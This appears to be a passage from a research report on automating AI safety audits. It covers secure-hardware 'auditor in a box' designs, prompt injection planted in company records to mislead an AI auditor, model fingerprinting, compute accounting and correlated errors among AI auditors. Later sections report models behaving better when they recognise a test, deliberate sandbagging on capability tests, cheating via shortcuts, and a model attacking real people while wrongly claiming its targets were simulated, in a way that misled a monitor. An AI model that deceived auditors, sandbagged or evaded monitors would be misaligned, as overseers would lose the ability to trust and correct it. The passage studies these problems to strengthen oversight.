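Suppose the model reports a forbidden launch because a message says "Falcon goes live today", but Falcon is an internal database. The company can appeal by correcting a minor error in the records and running the check again, or by proposing a second question, such as whether the product register lists Falcon as a database. Either appeal goes through the TEE under a prompt that both sides have signed, so the auditor never sees the register.

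A dishonest company could keep appealing until an appeal succeeded. To discourage this, the designers want the public log to include every appeal, even rejected ones. Readers could then distinguish a company that had one name corrected from one that had 30 appeals rejected.

The designers are too optimistic in thinking that this process can resolve "basically any dispute". They argue that a company that has received a false alarm will always have evidence to disprove it, but the evidence may be a conversation that nobody wrote down. Letting a company correct its own records is also risky in an audit, because the correction might remove evidence of a real violation. The TEE should at least keep a hash of the original record, so that a court or regulator could later check what the company changed.

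Appeals also catch only false alarms, not missed violations. A company that broke its rule and was cleared has no reason to appeal, and the auditor hasn't seen the records that would reveal the mistake. The designers want to make the model more sensitive, accepting more false alarms so that it misses fewer violations. This should help, but the auditor would still need another way to find out how many violations the model misses.

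### Records written to mislead the model

A company could put text in its records to manipulate the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. An open model makes this easier, because the company can practice on its own copy until it finds text that works.

The designers propose two technical defenses. The TEE could choose a model at random for each check from several listed in the plan, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret detector for suspicious text, since the company can't practice against a detector it has never seen. Because the detector would be unreviewed code running on the company's records, it would be allowed only to read them and return a very small output.

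"Agentic Witnessing" accepts that an AI auditor can't avoid reading misleading text, because it has to read the files, so the design relies on keeping evidence. Before the session, the company signs a list with a hash of every file. During the session, the company and the AI auditor both sign a running hash of everything that passes between them. If the company planted misleading text, it can't later deny that the text was there or claim that the auditor saw a different file.

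But only the company can decrypt the full record of the session, so the threat works only if a court or regulator can force the company to. An audit contract could require it to decrypt the record whenever there is good reason to suspect tampering.

### What the two sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and recent attacks have made that harder. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack published in September 2025. Researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain a signing key from an Intel chip in under 45 minutes, and could then forge attestations. A month later, an attack called TEE.fail extended the method to newer chips at the same cost.

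These attacks require physical access to the machine, so it matters who hosts it. A company that hosted its own audit could forge an attestation and run a program that always returns "no". If the auditor hosted it, the auditor might be able to read the company's confidential records. A neutral data center would be safer for both, though they would have to trust its staff. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI is that the hardware itself is hard to audit.

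According to Shumailov and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which run AI models, did not protect data in their own memory the way that TEEs in ordinary processors do. They also had no way to ensure that no data remained after use. Operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses.

The model also has to be capable enough, and both sides have to be able to inspect it. Even a very good model can't answer a question if the records lack the necessary context. For example, judging whether a company has accounted for all its computing time might require information about how its scheduling software assigns jobs.

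The prototype is far from ready to handle confidential data. It runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, but in the public demonstration anyone can sign in as both sides and see both sets of data. A restart can erase plans and records. Nobody with a strong reason to break the system has tried to, and the designers report no trial with a frontier developer's records.

The best evidence that a model can answer such questions comes from "Agentic Witnessing". Its AI auditor checked whether the code for 21 computer science papers had five properties that the papers described, such as implementing the system in the paper. As a control, the test also included code from a different paper, and the auditor could tell the difference. But the code was public, and nobody had written it to deceive an auditor. The prototype also sent material to an outside company's model, so that company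 could see some of the data.

### Comparison with PySyft and zero-knowledge proofs

PySyft is free software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets one organization run approved code on another's private data. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and what is now Britain's AI Security Institute used it with a TEE to test a model without either side revealing its data. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that each side made a fake version of its data, and a researcher wrote the test using only the fakes. The rest of the process resembled AVERI's later test of Gemini, with approved code and encrypted inputs.

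The "real" data were also stand-ins, consisting of GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% preparing and approving the test, even though everyone was on the same call and the test was tiny. Negotiating a plan for an AI auditor would probably take much longer, because both sides would have to predict how a model would interpret a prompt.

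OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not protect any real secrets. The 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did protect real secrets, but it required more trust in Google than the basic design does. Trask and colleagues' *Double Blind Evals* explains that AVERI could not inspect all the code, because replacing Google's private components with open ones would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the auditee, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. An auditor who suspected Google of cheating would want someone else to fill at least the last two roles.

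Both PySyft pilots tested an AI model, and neither used software to judge company records. EleutherAI describes a closer precedent, in which an outside evaluator used PySyft to look for harmful material in a developer's private training data. There too, a person wrote the analysis after studying fake data. Analysis written this way is more predictable than an AI auditor, but it can only answer questions that someone can express as code.

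A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a trusted chip. Suppose a company wants to prove that it has colored the points of a network with three colors so that connected points always differ, without showing the coloring. It swaps the three colors at random, covers every point and lets the auditor uncover any two connected points. The auditor sees two different colors but, because of the swap, learns nothing else. If one of the network's 20 connections joins points of the same color, a single round has a 5% chance of revealing it. After 100 rounds, each with a new random swap, the chance of missing it is below 1%. Real proofs use encryption instead of covers and are much more efficient.

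A company could use such a proof for an exact claim, for example that every launch in its register has a filter score of at least 99%. The proof would be stronger than a TEE's attestation because it depends on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. But it can't establish whether a message describes a launch. A company could prove that a particular model answered "no" after reading a particular message, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the answer was right, and Gloria Z notes that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

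TEEs add much less overhead. Duddu and He cite figures below 7%, although *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found that a simple, unoptimized setup ran 1.87 times slower. Even that slowdown would be acceptable for a weekly check.

| Method | What it hides | What it proves | Main cost | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in a box | The company's records | That the agreed program and model produced the answer | Negotiating the plan; trust in the chip and the model | Judgments about written records |
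| PySyft with a TEE | The developer's model and the evaluator's test questions | That the approved code produced the result | Reviewing the code; trust in the chip | Tests and analyses that people can write as code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company's data | That an exact statement about the data is true | Very heavy computing for anything involving a large model | Exact claims, such as minimum scores |
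| Secure multi-party computation | Each side's data | Usually nothing to outsiders; the participants get the result | Minutes per token, even for a small model | Short calculations on both sides' data |

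## Which audit tasks could be handed to an automated auditor

An audit requires somebody to test models and read records, but also to decide what to examine, choose the standard, talk to staff, visit buildings and reach a conclusion. Software can take over a task only if it has enough judgment and can see the evidence. A better AI model helps only with the judgment, so it still couldn't check test results on a server that the auditor can't reach.

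When the tool fails at a task, it needs more intelligence if a human expert with the same access would succeed, and more access if the expert would fail too.

### Planning

To set the scope, an auditor needs a list of the company's models, products and computing sites. Software could compare the list with live settings and flag anything missing, but people negotiate the scope because it goes into a contract. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope during an audit, since a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form only. An auditor in a box lacks that freedom because, to protect the company's secrets, it rejects any question outside the signed plan, even one that follows up a lead.

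Criteria are easier to draft automatically, because most of the material is text. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype that drafts criteria for workplace AI agents. It reads a description of an agent, identifies its dependencies and lists the conditions the agent must meet. A similar tool could turn a developer's safety framework into a list of checkable statements. People would still have to decide, for example, whether blocking 99% of attacks is good enough, and they should do so before seeing any results.

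### Running tests and reading records

Auditing agents already run tests, while people choose the threats and read the worst transcripts. Agents can also check the tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent a test's instructions and, where available, the record of a model's attempt. The agent decides whether the test was fair and well specified. In a safety audit, a faulty test can make a model look harmless. For example, a model might fail a hacking test only because the instructions never named the file it had to find.

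To reproduce a company's own tests, the auditor needs the test code, the settings, the grading rules and the exact version of the model. Rerunning the tests is then mostly mechanical, although it can take a lot of computing power. If the new result differs from the published one, somebody has to find out why.

The best evidence on how well AI can read records comes from other kinds of audit. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents on workpapers, the documents in which financial auditors record their checks and findings. The agents completed substantial parts of the workpapers and were considerably faster than human auditors, but their work did not consistently support an audit conclusion until someone corrected it.

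*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) found that, in audits against Germany's IT-security standard, AI agents were very good at extracting information from documents but bad at applying the standard's strict rules. Under those rules, how much protection a computer needs depends on what runs on it, so a single missed connection can make a whole chain of ratings wrong. Ordinary code could apply the rules without error, but it would still get the wrong answer if the AI model had missed a connection. The paper recommends using AI to prepare the material for a human auditor.

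An agent might also help a person check someone else's report. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) put false claims into an AI-written research paper and gave four reviewers agents that could answer questions about the underlying records. Four other reviewers had the code but no AI tools. A trial with eight reviewers can show whether the method is workable, but not how much it helps.

### Checking which model customers get

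An audit of one model is of little use to customers who are using another. A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that helps identify it. For instance, language models asked for random numbers pick some numbers too often, and which numbers these are varies by model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such patterns to identify a model from many single-token answers.

These tests can need few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sent five prompts 50 times each to services running 16 different models. The 250 answers were enough to distinguish honest service from all 240 possible swaps of one model for another, even within the same family. Services do swap or alter models. *One Token Is Enough* cites earlier research in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models did not match the original weights.

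Fingerprints work less well against a company that is trying to cheat, because it could recognize five well-known prompts and send only those to the audited model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognize, but it scores the answers with the claimed model itself, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed. The paper also cites evidence that fingerprints can be faked, and that the same weights can give different answers on different serving software. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks on outputs alone are often not robust against realistic swaps. A match is therefore good evidence against a careless mix-up but weaker evidence against fraud. Attestation from secure hardware would be stronger evidence.

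### People, buildings and conclusions

An AI system can prepare interview questions by looking for gaps in the documents, but the main proposals leave the interviews to people. Interviews are hard to automate partly because employees decide whether to share what they remember. Some staff might speak more freely to software, while others might assume that their manager will read the transcript. An auditor would need to test how staff respond before relying on automated interviews.

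Physical access is almost the only limit on automating site visits. Cameras and sensors can monitor a door or a power cable, but a person has to install them, check that nobody has moved them, and decide which other rooms to inspect.

Monitoring for changes is the easiest task to automate once the tool has a live connection. The prototype for workplace agents, for example, can assess whatever someone gives it, but it runs continuously only if somebody connects it to a scheduler.

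Reaching a conclusion takes more judgment than any other audit task. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for example, the reviewers had to judge both whether each statement was accurate and whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough. An AI system can draft such an assessment or look for flaws in one, but doing well at filling in workpapers is weak evidence that the system can make the final decision.

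| Task | Access it needs | Automation so far | What a person still does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | List of models, products and sites; computing records | Proposed, for tracking which systems are in use | Negotiates the scope and changes it when a lead appears | Access |
| Setting criteria | Policies, laws and safety cases | Shown in a prototype for workplace agents | Decides how strict to be | Judgment |
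| Running tests | Black-box access at least; safeguards off for stronger tests | Shown | Chooses threats and reads the worst transcripts | Judgment |
| Reproducing company tests | Test code, settings, grading rules and the exact model | Proposed | Explains any differences | Access |
| Reading documents and logs | Outside-the-box access | Partly shown, mostly in other kinds of audit | Checks the findings and asks what is missing | Both |
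| Checking the deployed model | Customer account and a reference model | Shown for complete swaps | Investigates mismatches | Access |
| Interviewing staff | Employees who can speak in confidence | Main proposals leave it to people | Asks, listens and follows up | Access |
| Inspecting sites | Entry to offices and data centers | Sensors proposed; people make the visits | Chooses where to look | Access |
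| Watching for change | Live settings and logs, or regular test access | Partly shown | Decides whether a change matters | Access |
| Judging and reporting | All the evidence above | Drafting partly shown in financial audits | Weighs the evidence and signs the report | Judgment |

### A worked example

Suppose the company with the cyberattack filter releases a new model and hires auditors for a four-month audit at AAL-2, the moderate level. It has announced that the filter blocked 99.2% of 10,000 attack requests before launch, which satisfied its 99% rule. The figures in this example are invented.

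The lead auditor and the company agree that the audit will cover the model, the filter and the launch decision. An AI system reads the company's framework and drafts 60 statements to check. The auditors discard 15 that are too vague, add five of their own and set the pass marks before testing starts.

Software reruns the company's test with the company's code and also gets 99.2%. Auditing agents then write 10,000 new requests of similar difficulty, and the filter blocks 98.5% of them. That gap is much too large to be chance. An auditor reads the 150 answers that got through and finds that 70 of them begin with a refusal but then provide the attack code. The company's grading program counts such answers as blocked. If the auditors did the same, only 80 answers would count as getting through, and the new result would also be 99.2%.

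The agents found the discrepancy, but a person has to decide what "blocked" means. The auditors conclude that an answer containing working attack code is not blocked, so the filter did not meet the 99% rule in their test. They also record the versions of the agents and prompts they used, as *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends. Without that record, they might not be able to tell whether a different result next year came from a change in the agents or in the model.

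Meanwhile, an AI system reads 40,000 messages and documents about the launch and produces a timeline with a source for each entry. Like the workplace prototype, it marks anything it can't establish as "unknown", including who approved the filter's final threshold. Another agent sends 250 requests from ordinary customer accounts, and the fingerprint matches the audited model. This level doesn't require a site visit.

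An auditor then asks an engineer about the missing approval. She says that managers agreed on the threshold by phone, and mentions that the same call covered a government customer's version, which doesn't have the filter. That version is not on the company's list. The AI system had read every record it received correctly, but nobody had given it access to the records of the government version.

The auditors can still report on the public product, but they can't say that the company applies its filter wherever it should. They now have to find out whether the omission was an accident and whether there are other unlisted versions.

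### The completeness problem

Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of showing that nothing relevant was withheld. Even a small omission can have serious consequences, because an engineer can switch off a safety feature with a simple change or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

Proving that a company follows a stated process is much easier than proving that it does nothing outside that process. If the company says it tests every launch in its register, an auditor can read the register, find the tests and repeat some of them. To show that there were no other launches, the company would have to account for every computer that could run a model, including any it never mentioned. An automated auditor can prove that an agreed program read the register every week, but not that managers recorded every launch in it.

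A more intelligent auditor can help find omissions that leave traces. For instance, an AI system that reads invoices might notice a payment for servers that aren't on the company's list. But a company that wanted to hide the servers could withhold the invoice too. After its pilot assessment of four developers, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors. Such standards would make it clearer when an omission is a violation, but they might not help auditors find it.

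Most of the technical remedies require the company to account for the full amount of something it can't easily hide, such as its computing power.

### Computing records

In compute accounting, an auditor measures how much computing power a company used and checks how much of it the declared work explains. If declared work explains nearly all of it, the company had little left for a large secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that this conclusion covers only the computing clusters included in the accounts.

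Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and can explain 97% of their use over a month. The unexplained 3% equals 3,000 chips running all month. That may be too little to train a new frontier model, but it is plenty to remove an existing model's safeguards by fine-tuning. Compute accounting is therefore much better at ruling out large hidden training runs than small dangerous changes. Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to accept many claims about computing use without verifying them.

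Software can match job records with chip use, but finding computers that are missing from the accounts takes other evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests spot checks of chip sales and electricity data, along with inspections. It notes that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Software could search sales and power data for anomalies, and inspectors could then visit the suspicious sites. A few hundred rented chips would be much harder to find than a data center of that size.

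*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes checking what goes in and out of a data center instead. A device on the outside connections would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the company kept the original data. The auditor could later select some hashes and have the company send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether declared work had produced it. Optical splitters would let the company see everything the auditor receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

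The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out over the network unnoticed, though it would not stop the computation itself. It would run automatically. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. But people or sensors would still have to guard the building against hidden cables and USB sticks, and the design doesn't cover undeclared computers elsewhere.

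### Proof of training

A company may have added undeclared data to a training run even if an auditor knows how much computing power the run used. Proof of training is evidence that a particular model came from the declared data and procedure.

The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it and compare the weights, but an honest repeat usually gives slightly different weights because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so an auditor can't tell whether a small discrepancy comes from rounding or tampering.

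In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Training took roughly five times as long as with standard optimized software. The team also published all the training data, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to do.

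*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation and reveals less. At every update, the trainer records short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The system then replays a random selection of updates to check them. An auditor can also ask whether a given document was in the training data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method made training at most 1.19 times slower. But the practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it, which a frontier developer with strong security engineers might be able to do.

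*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies sealed records and selective replay to outsourced fine-tuning. Its current version shows the auditor the data for each step the auditor replays, which zero-knowledge proofs could avoid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company first proves that its weights came from a fixed set of data, and auditors can later ask questions about both the weights and the data. But Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow for training. One they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

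Software can do nearly all the work in these methods. They solve the completeness problem within one training run, because undeclared data would change the record. But they don't show that the company has no other training runs, so an auditor would still need compute accounting. Similarly, model fingerprints can show that one service runs the audited model, but not that the company has no other services.

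### Random sampling

An auditor who can't check every record can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its records. For large sets of records, the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many records there are.

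Sampling is much worse at finding a single exception. Open-1B's training had roughly 85,000 steps. If only one contained harmful data, replaying 3,200 random steps would have less than a 4% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps and together cover the whole run.

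The company must also be unable to predict the sample. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a way to ensure this in a network of shared computers. The operator must log a receipt for every job by a deadline, and a public source releases a random number only after the deadline has passed. A program combines that number with each receipt to get a value between 0 and 1, and selects the job for audit if the value is below the agreed audit rate. A rate of 0.02 would select about 2% of the jobs. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly skip a job it doesn't want audited.

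An AI developer could apply the same rule to its launch records, so nobody would need to choose the sample. But the sample could never include a launch that managers hadn't logged.

### Whistleblowers and return visits

Someone usually knows about an omission even if no record of it reaches the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels for employees who report concerns, and rewards for revealing serious omissions. Software can receive the reports, protect the sender's identity and compare the claims with computing records. But it can't make employees willing to risk their careers, and the channels and rewards fail if the few people who know about the omission all want to hide it.

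A human auditor can also return every few months to see what the automated tools have missed. The auditor could ask staff to show how they launch a model today, then check whether the tool receives data about each step. This could reveal, for example, that the company had moved its launches to a new system while the tool kept reading the old register and reporting no violations.

The auditor could also arrange a drill in which a trusted employee enters a fake launch that breaks the release rule. If the weekly check reports no violation, either the connection or the model that reads the records has failed. Software could run such drills every week, but they test only the connections somebody already knows about. In the worked example, a person found the government version only by asking about something else and noticing an unexpected answer.

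## How far an automated auditor's verdict can be relied on

An auditor who plants a fake violation every week can count how often an automated tool misses it. That miss rate largely determines how much we can rely on a report of no serious flaws.

### The arithmetic of passes and misses

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious flaw. An automated auditor catches 60% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, but 60% is close to the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reached on planted flaws with its best tool.

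The auditor passes 40 of the 100 flawed models and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so a model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of having the flaw, down from 10% before the audit. A pass is therefore evidence that a model is sound, but weaker evidence than most people would expect from the words "passed an audit". The auditor also flags 60 flawed models and 45 sound ones, so more than 40% of its flags are false.

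These results depend on how common flaws are as well as on the auditor. If only 1% of models had the flaw, a model that passed would have a 0.4% chance of having it. If half of them did, the chance would be 30%. Nobody knows the share among frontier models, so an auditor's catch rate alone isn't enough to calculate the probability that a model is safe.

An automated auditor is easy to run again. If five runs make independent errors and a model has to pass all of them, only about 1 of the 100 flawed models gets through, and the chance of a flaw in a passing model falls to about 0.15%. However, 204 sound models get at least one false alarm, which somebody has to investigate. If all five runs have the same blind spot and miss the same 40 flawed models, the extra runs don't catch any more of them. They can even make a clean report slightly less reliable, because random false alarms remove sound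 models from the group that passes while the 40 flawed ones stay in it.

| Passes | Flawed models that pass, of 100 | Sound models that pass, of 900 | Chance that a passing model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Five, with independent errors | 1 | 696 | 0.15% |
| Five, with identical errors | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Five, with identical misses but independent false alarms | 40 | 696 | 5.4% |
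| Five, with 20 flaws invisible to every pass | 20 | 696 | 2.8% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. The auditor catches each visible flaw 75% of the time, so it also catches 60 flaws in one pass. After five passes, it has found almost all the flaws it can find.

Repeated runs of one agent seem to share blind spots. In AuditBench, the agent that could only chat with its targets identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but models that defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With transcripts from Petri, it identified the first kind in 37 runs and the second in 41. The transcripts made the agent slightly worse overall, but a run with them would still be a good second pass. If runs are independent, two chat-only runs would both miss a deferential model 54% of the time, compared with 26% for one run of each kind.

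If an automated auditor read company records every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that never broke its rule would face two or three false alarms a year. If managers always described violations in words that the auditor misread, all 52 checks could miss them.

### Different models, similar mistakes

The obvious remedy is to add an auditor from another developer. How much this helps depends on how often both auditors miss the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the two auditors miss a flaw with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both miss it with probability

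*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, *ρ* is zero and only the first term remains. An auditor that misses 10% of flaws and another that misses 5% would then both miss 0.5%. If the better auditor's misses were all among the other's, both would miss 5%, ten times as many.

Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models true and false claims from five datasets, read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different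 families (8.9% against 8.4%). Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but whether they came from the same family was a poor predictor of how many false claims both accepted.

Making the auditors better helps far more than buying them from different companies. Suppose two auditors each miss 40 of the 100 flawed models. The formula gives about 25 models missed by both at a correlation of 0.36, and about 22 at 0.26. If each auditor instead missed only 20, with the correlation still at 0.36, the number missed by both would fall to about 10.

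Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one pair, but they were wrong together on 51. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, against a prediction of 99.99% for independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

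Kohli converts this overlap into a number of "effective votes", *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is their average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

Kohli defines the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed strongly about a third of the pairs, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't share. Sorting sentences is also very different from investigating a model for a week. But other studies have also found that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*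 (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow, so a panel of models that works today could lose some of its independence as its members improve.

A different kind of AI system may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge. The language models made nearly all of the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. The paper can't separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions. Unwritten conventions are also likely to mislead models that read company records. If staff never call a ten-customer trial a "release", every model that reads their messages may conclude that there was no release.

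Developers often audit their own models with another of their own models, and these studies suggest the overlap would be greatest in that case. Safety training can also give auditor models from different developers the same blind spot. *ANCHOR* describes the problem of auditor models refusing to act as malicious users, and all the models that refuse leave the same attacks untried.

### Preference for a model's own output

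Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that AI judges prefer text they generated. An auditor with this preference would be too lenient toward a target built from the same model and toward any test or report it had written.

Anthropic tested whether Claude models score a conversation higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

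The small effect in Anthropic's test doesn't rule out other ways a model might favor its own work, because the test changed only the name on the work. A model could also prefer its own work because it has the same gaps in knowledge when it grades as when it writes. If it wrongly believes that a safeguard stops an attack, it will recommend the safeguard and later approve the recommendation, even if the author's name is hidden.

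Anthropic used to have its previous frontier model, with some guardrails removed, audit the new one so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the same summary, the scores showed consistent trends under both auditors, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favored itself. That is reassuring about favoritism, but both auditors came from Anthropic, and they would also have agreed if they had missed the same problems.

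### Targets that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. If it leads the target to behave unusually well in tests, every auditor sees the same good behavior, and a better auditor model may not reveal how the target behaves outside them.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on December 2. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently.

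Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each conversation, and a judge model scored the result. The judge linked awareness of a test to a choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum user named cheema complains that the company says almost nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct a score for an effect of unknown size and direction.

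The direct evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat by taking a shortcut, with and without an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

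If an auditor ran that task ten times on Fable 5.2, the chance of seeing at least one shortcut would be 98% without the extra line and 52% with it. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Naming the right purpose moved the success rate in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The extra line in peralice's experiment partly gave away the purpose of the task, which may be why it had such a strong effect.

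Auditors should worry more about whether a model can guess what a test measures than about whether it suspects it is being tested. If a scenario involves a dishonest employer and the only interesting decision is whether to report a crime, the model can guess what the test measures, even if the emails in the scenario are realistic.

A target model's behaviour is also harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. If it attacks a company in a test and its reasoning text calls the company imaginary, the auditor may dismiss the attack as harmless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In replicas of an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked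 directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An automated auditor can accept such reasons too, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning in a similar incident would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because failing them counts as evidence of safety. Suppose a model could complete 60% of an auditor's hacking tasks but deliberately completes only 10%. Five auditors from five developers would all record about 10%, and their agreement would make the false result seem more reliable.

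CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes what AISI knew at the end of 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence of models trying it spontaneously. AI can change a lot in a year, so auditors shouldn't assume this is still true.

In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Black-box access was not enough in that game, so better access, such as permission to fine-tune the target, matters more for detecting sandbagging than a second opinion.

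### Measuring the miss rate

The most direct way to measure an auditor's catch rate is to add known flaws to the models or records it examines, without telling it which ones they are, and count how many it finds. A small number of flaws gives only a rough estimate. An auditor that finds 12 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. In the example of 1,000 models, the chance that a passing model has a flaw would then be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. If the auditor finds 60 of 100, the range for the catch rate narrows to about 50% to 70%.

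Measuring an auditor's false-alarm rate also requires testing it on models with nothing wrong with them. AuditBench included no such models and let its agent make ten guesses per run, so it could measure only misses. Anthropic's saboteur game included only two, so a reviewer who cleared both could still have a high false-alarm rate.

Automated auditors are much easier to test than human auditors because they can be run repeatedly. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each target, which came to nearly 900 runs for each set of tools. Anthropic considers it almost impossible to recruit enough expert human auditors to get statistically meaningful results.

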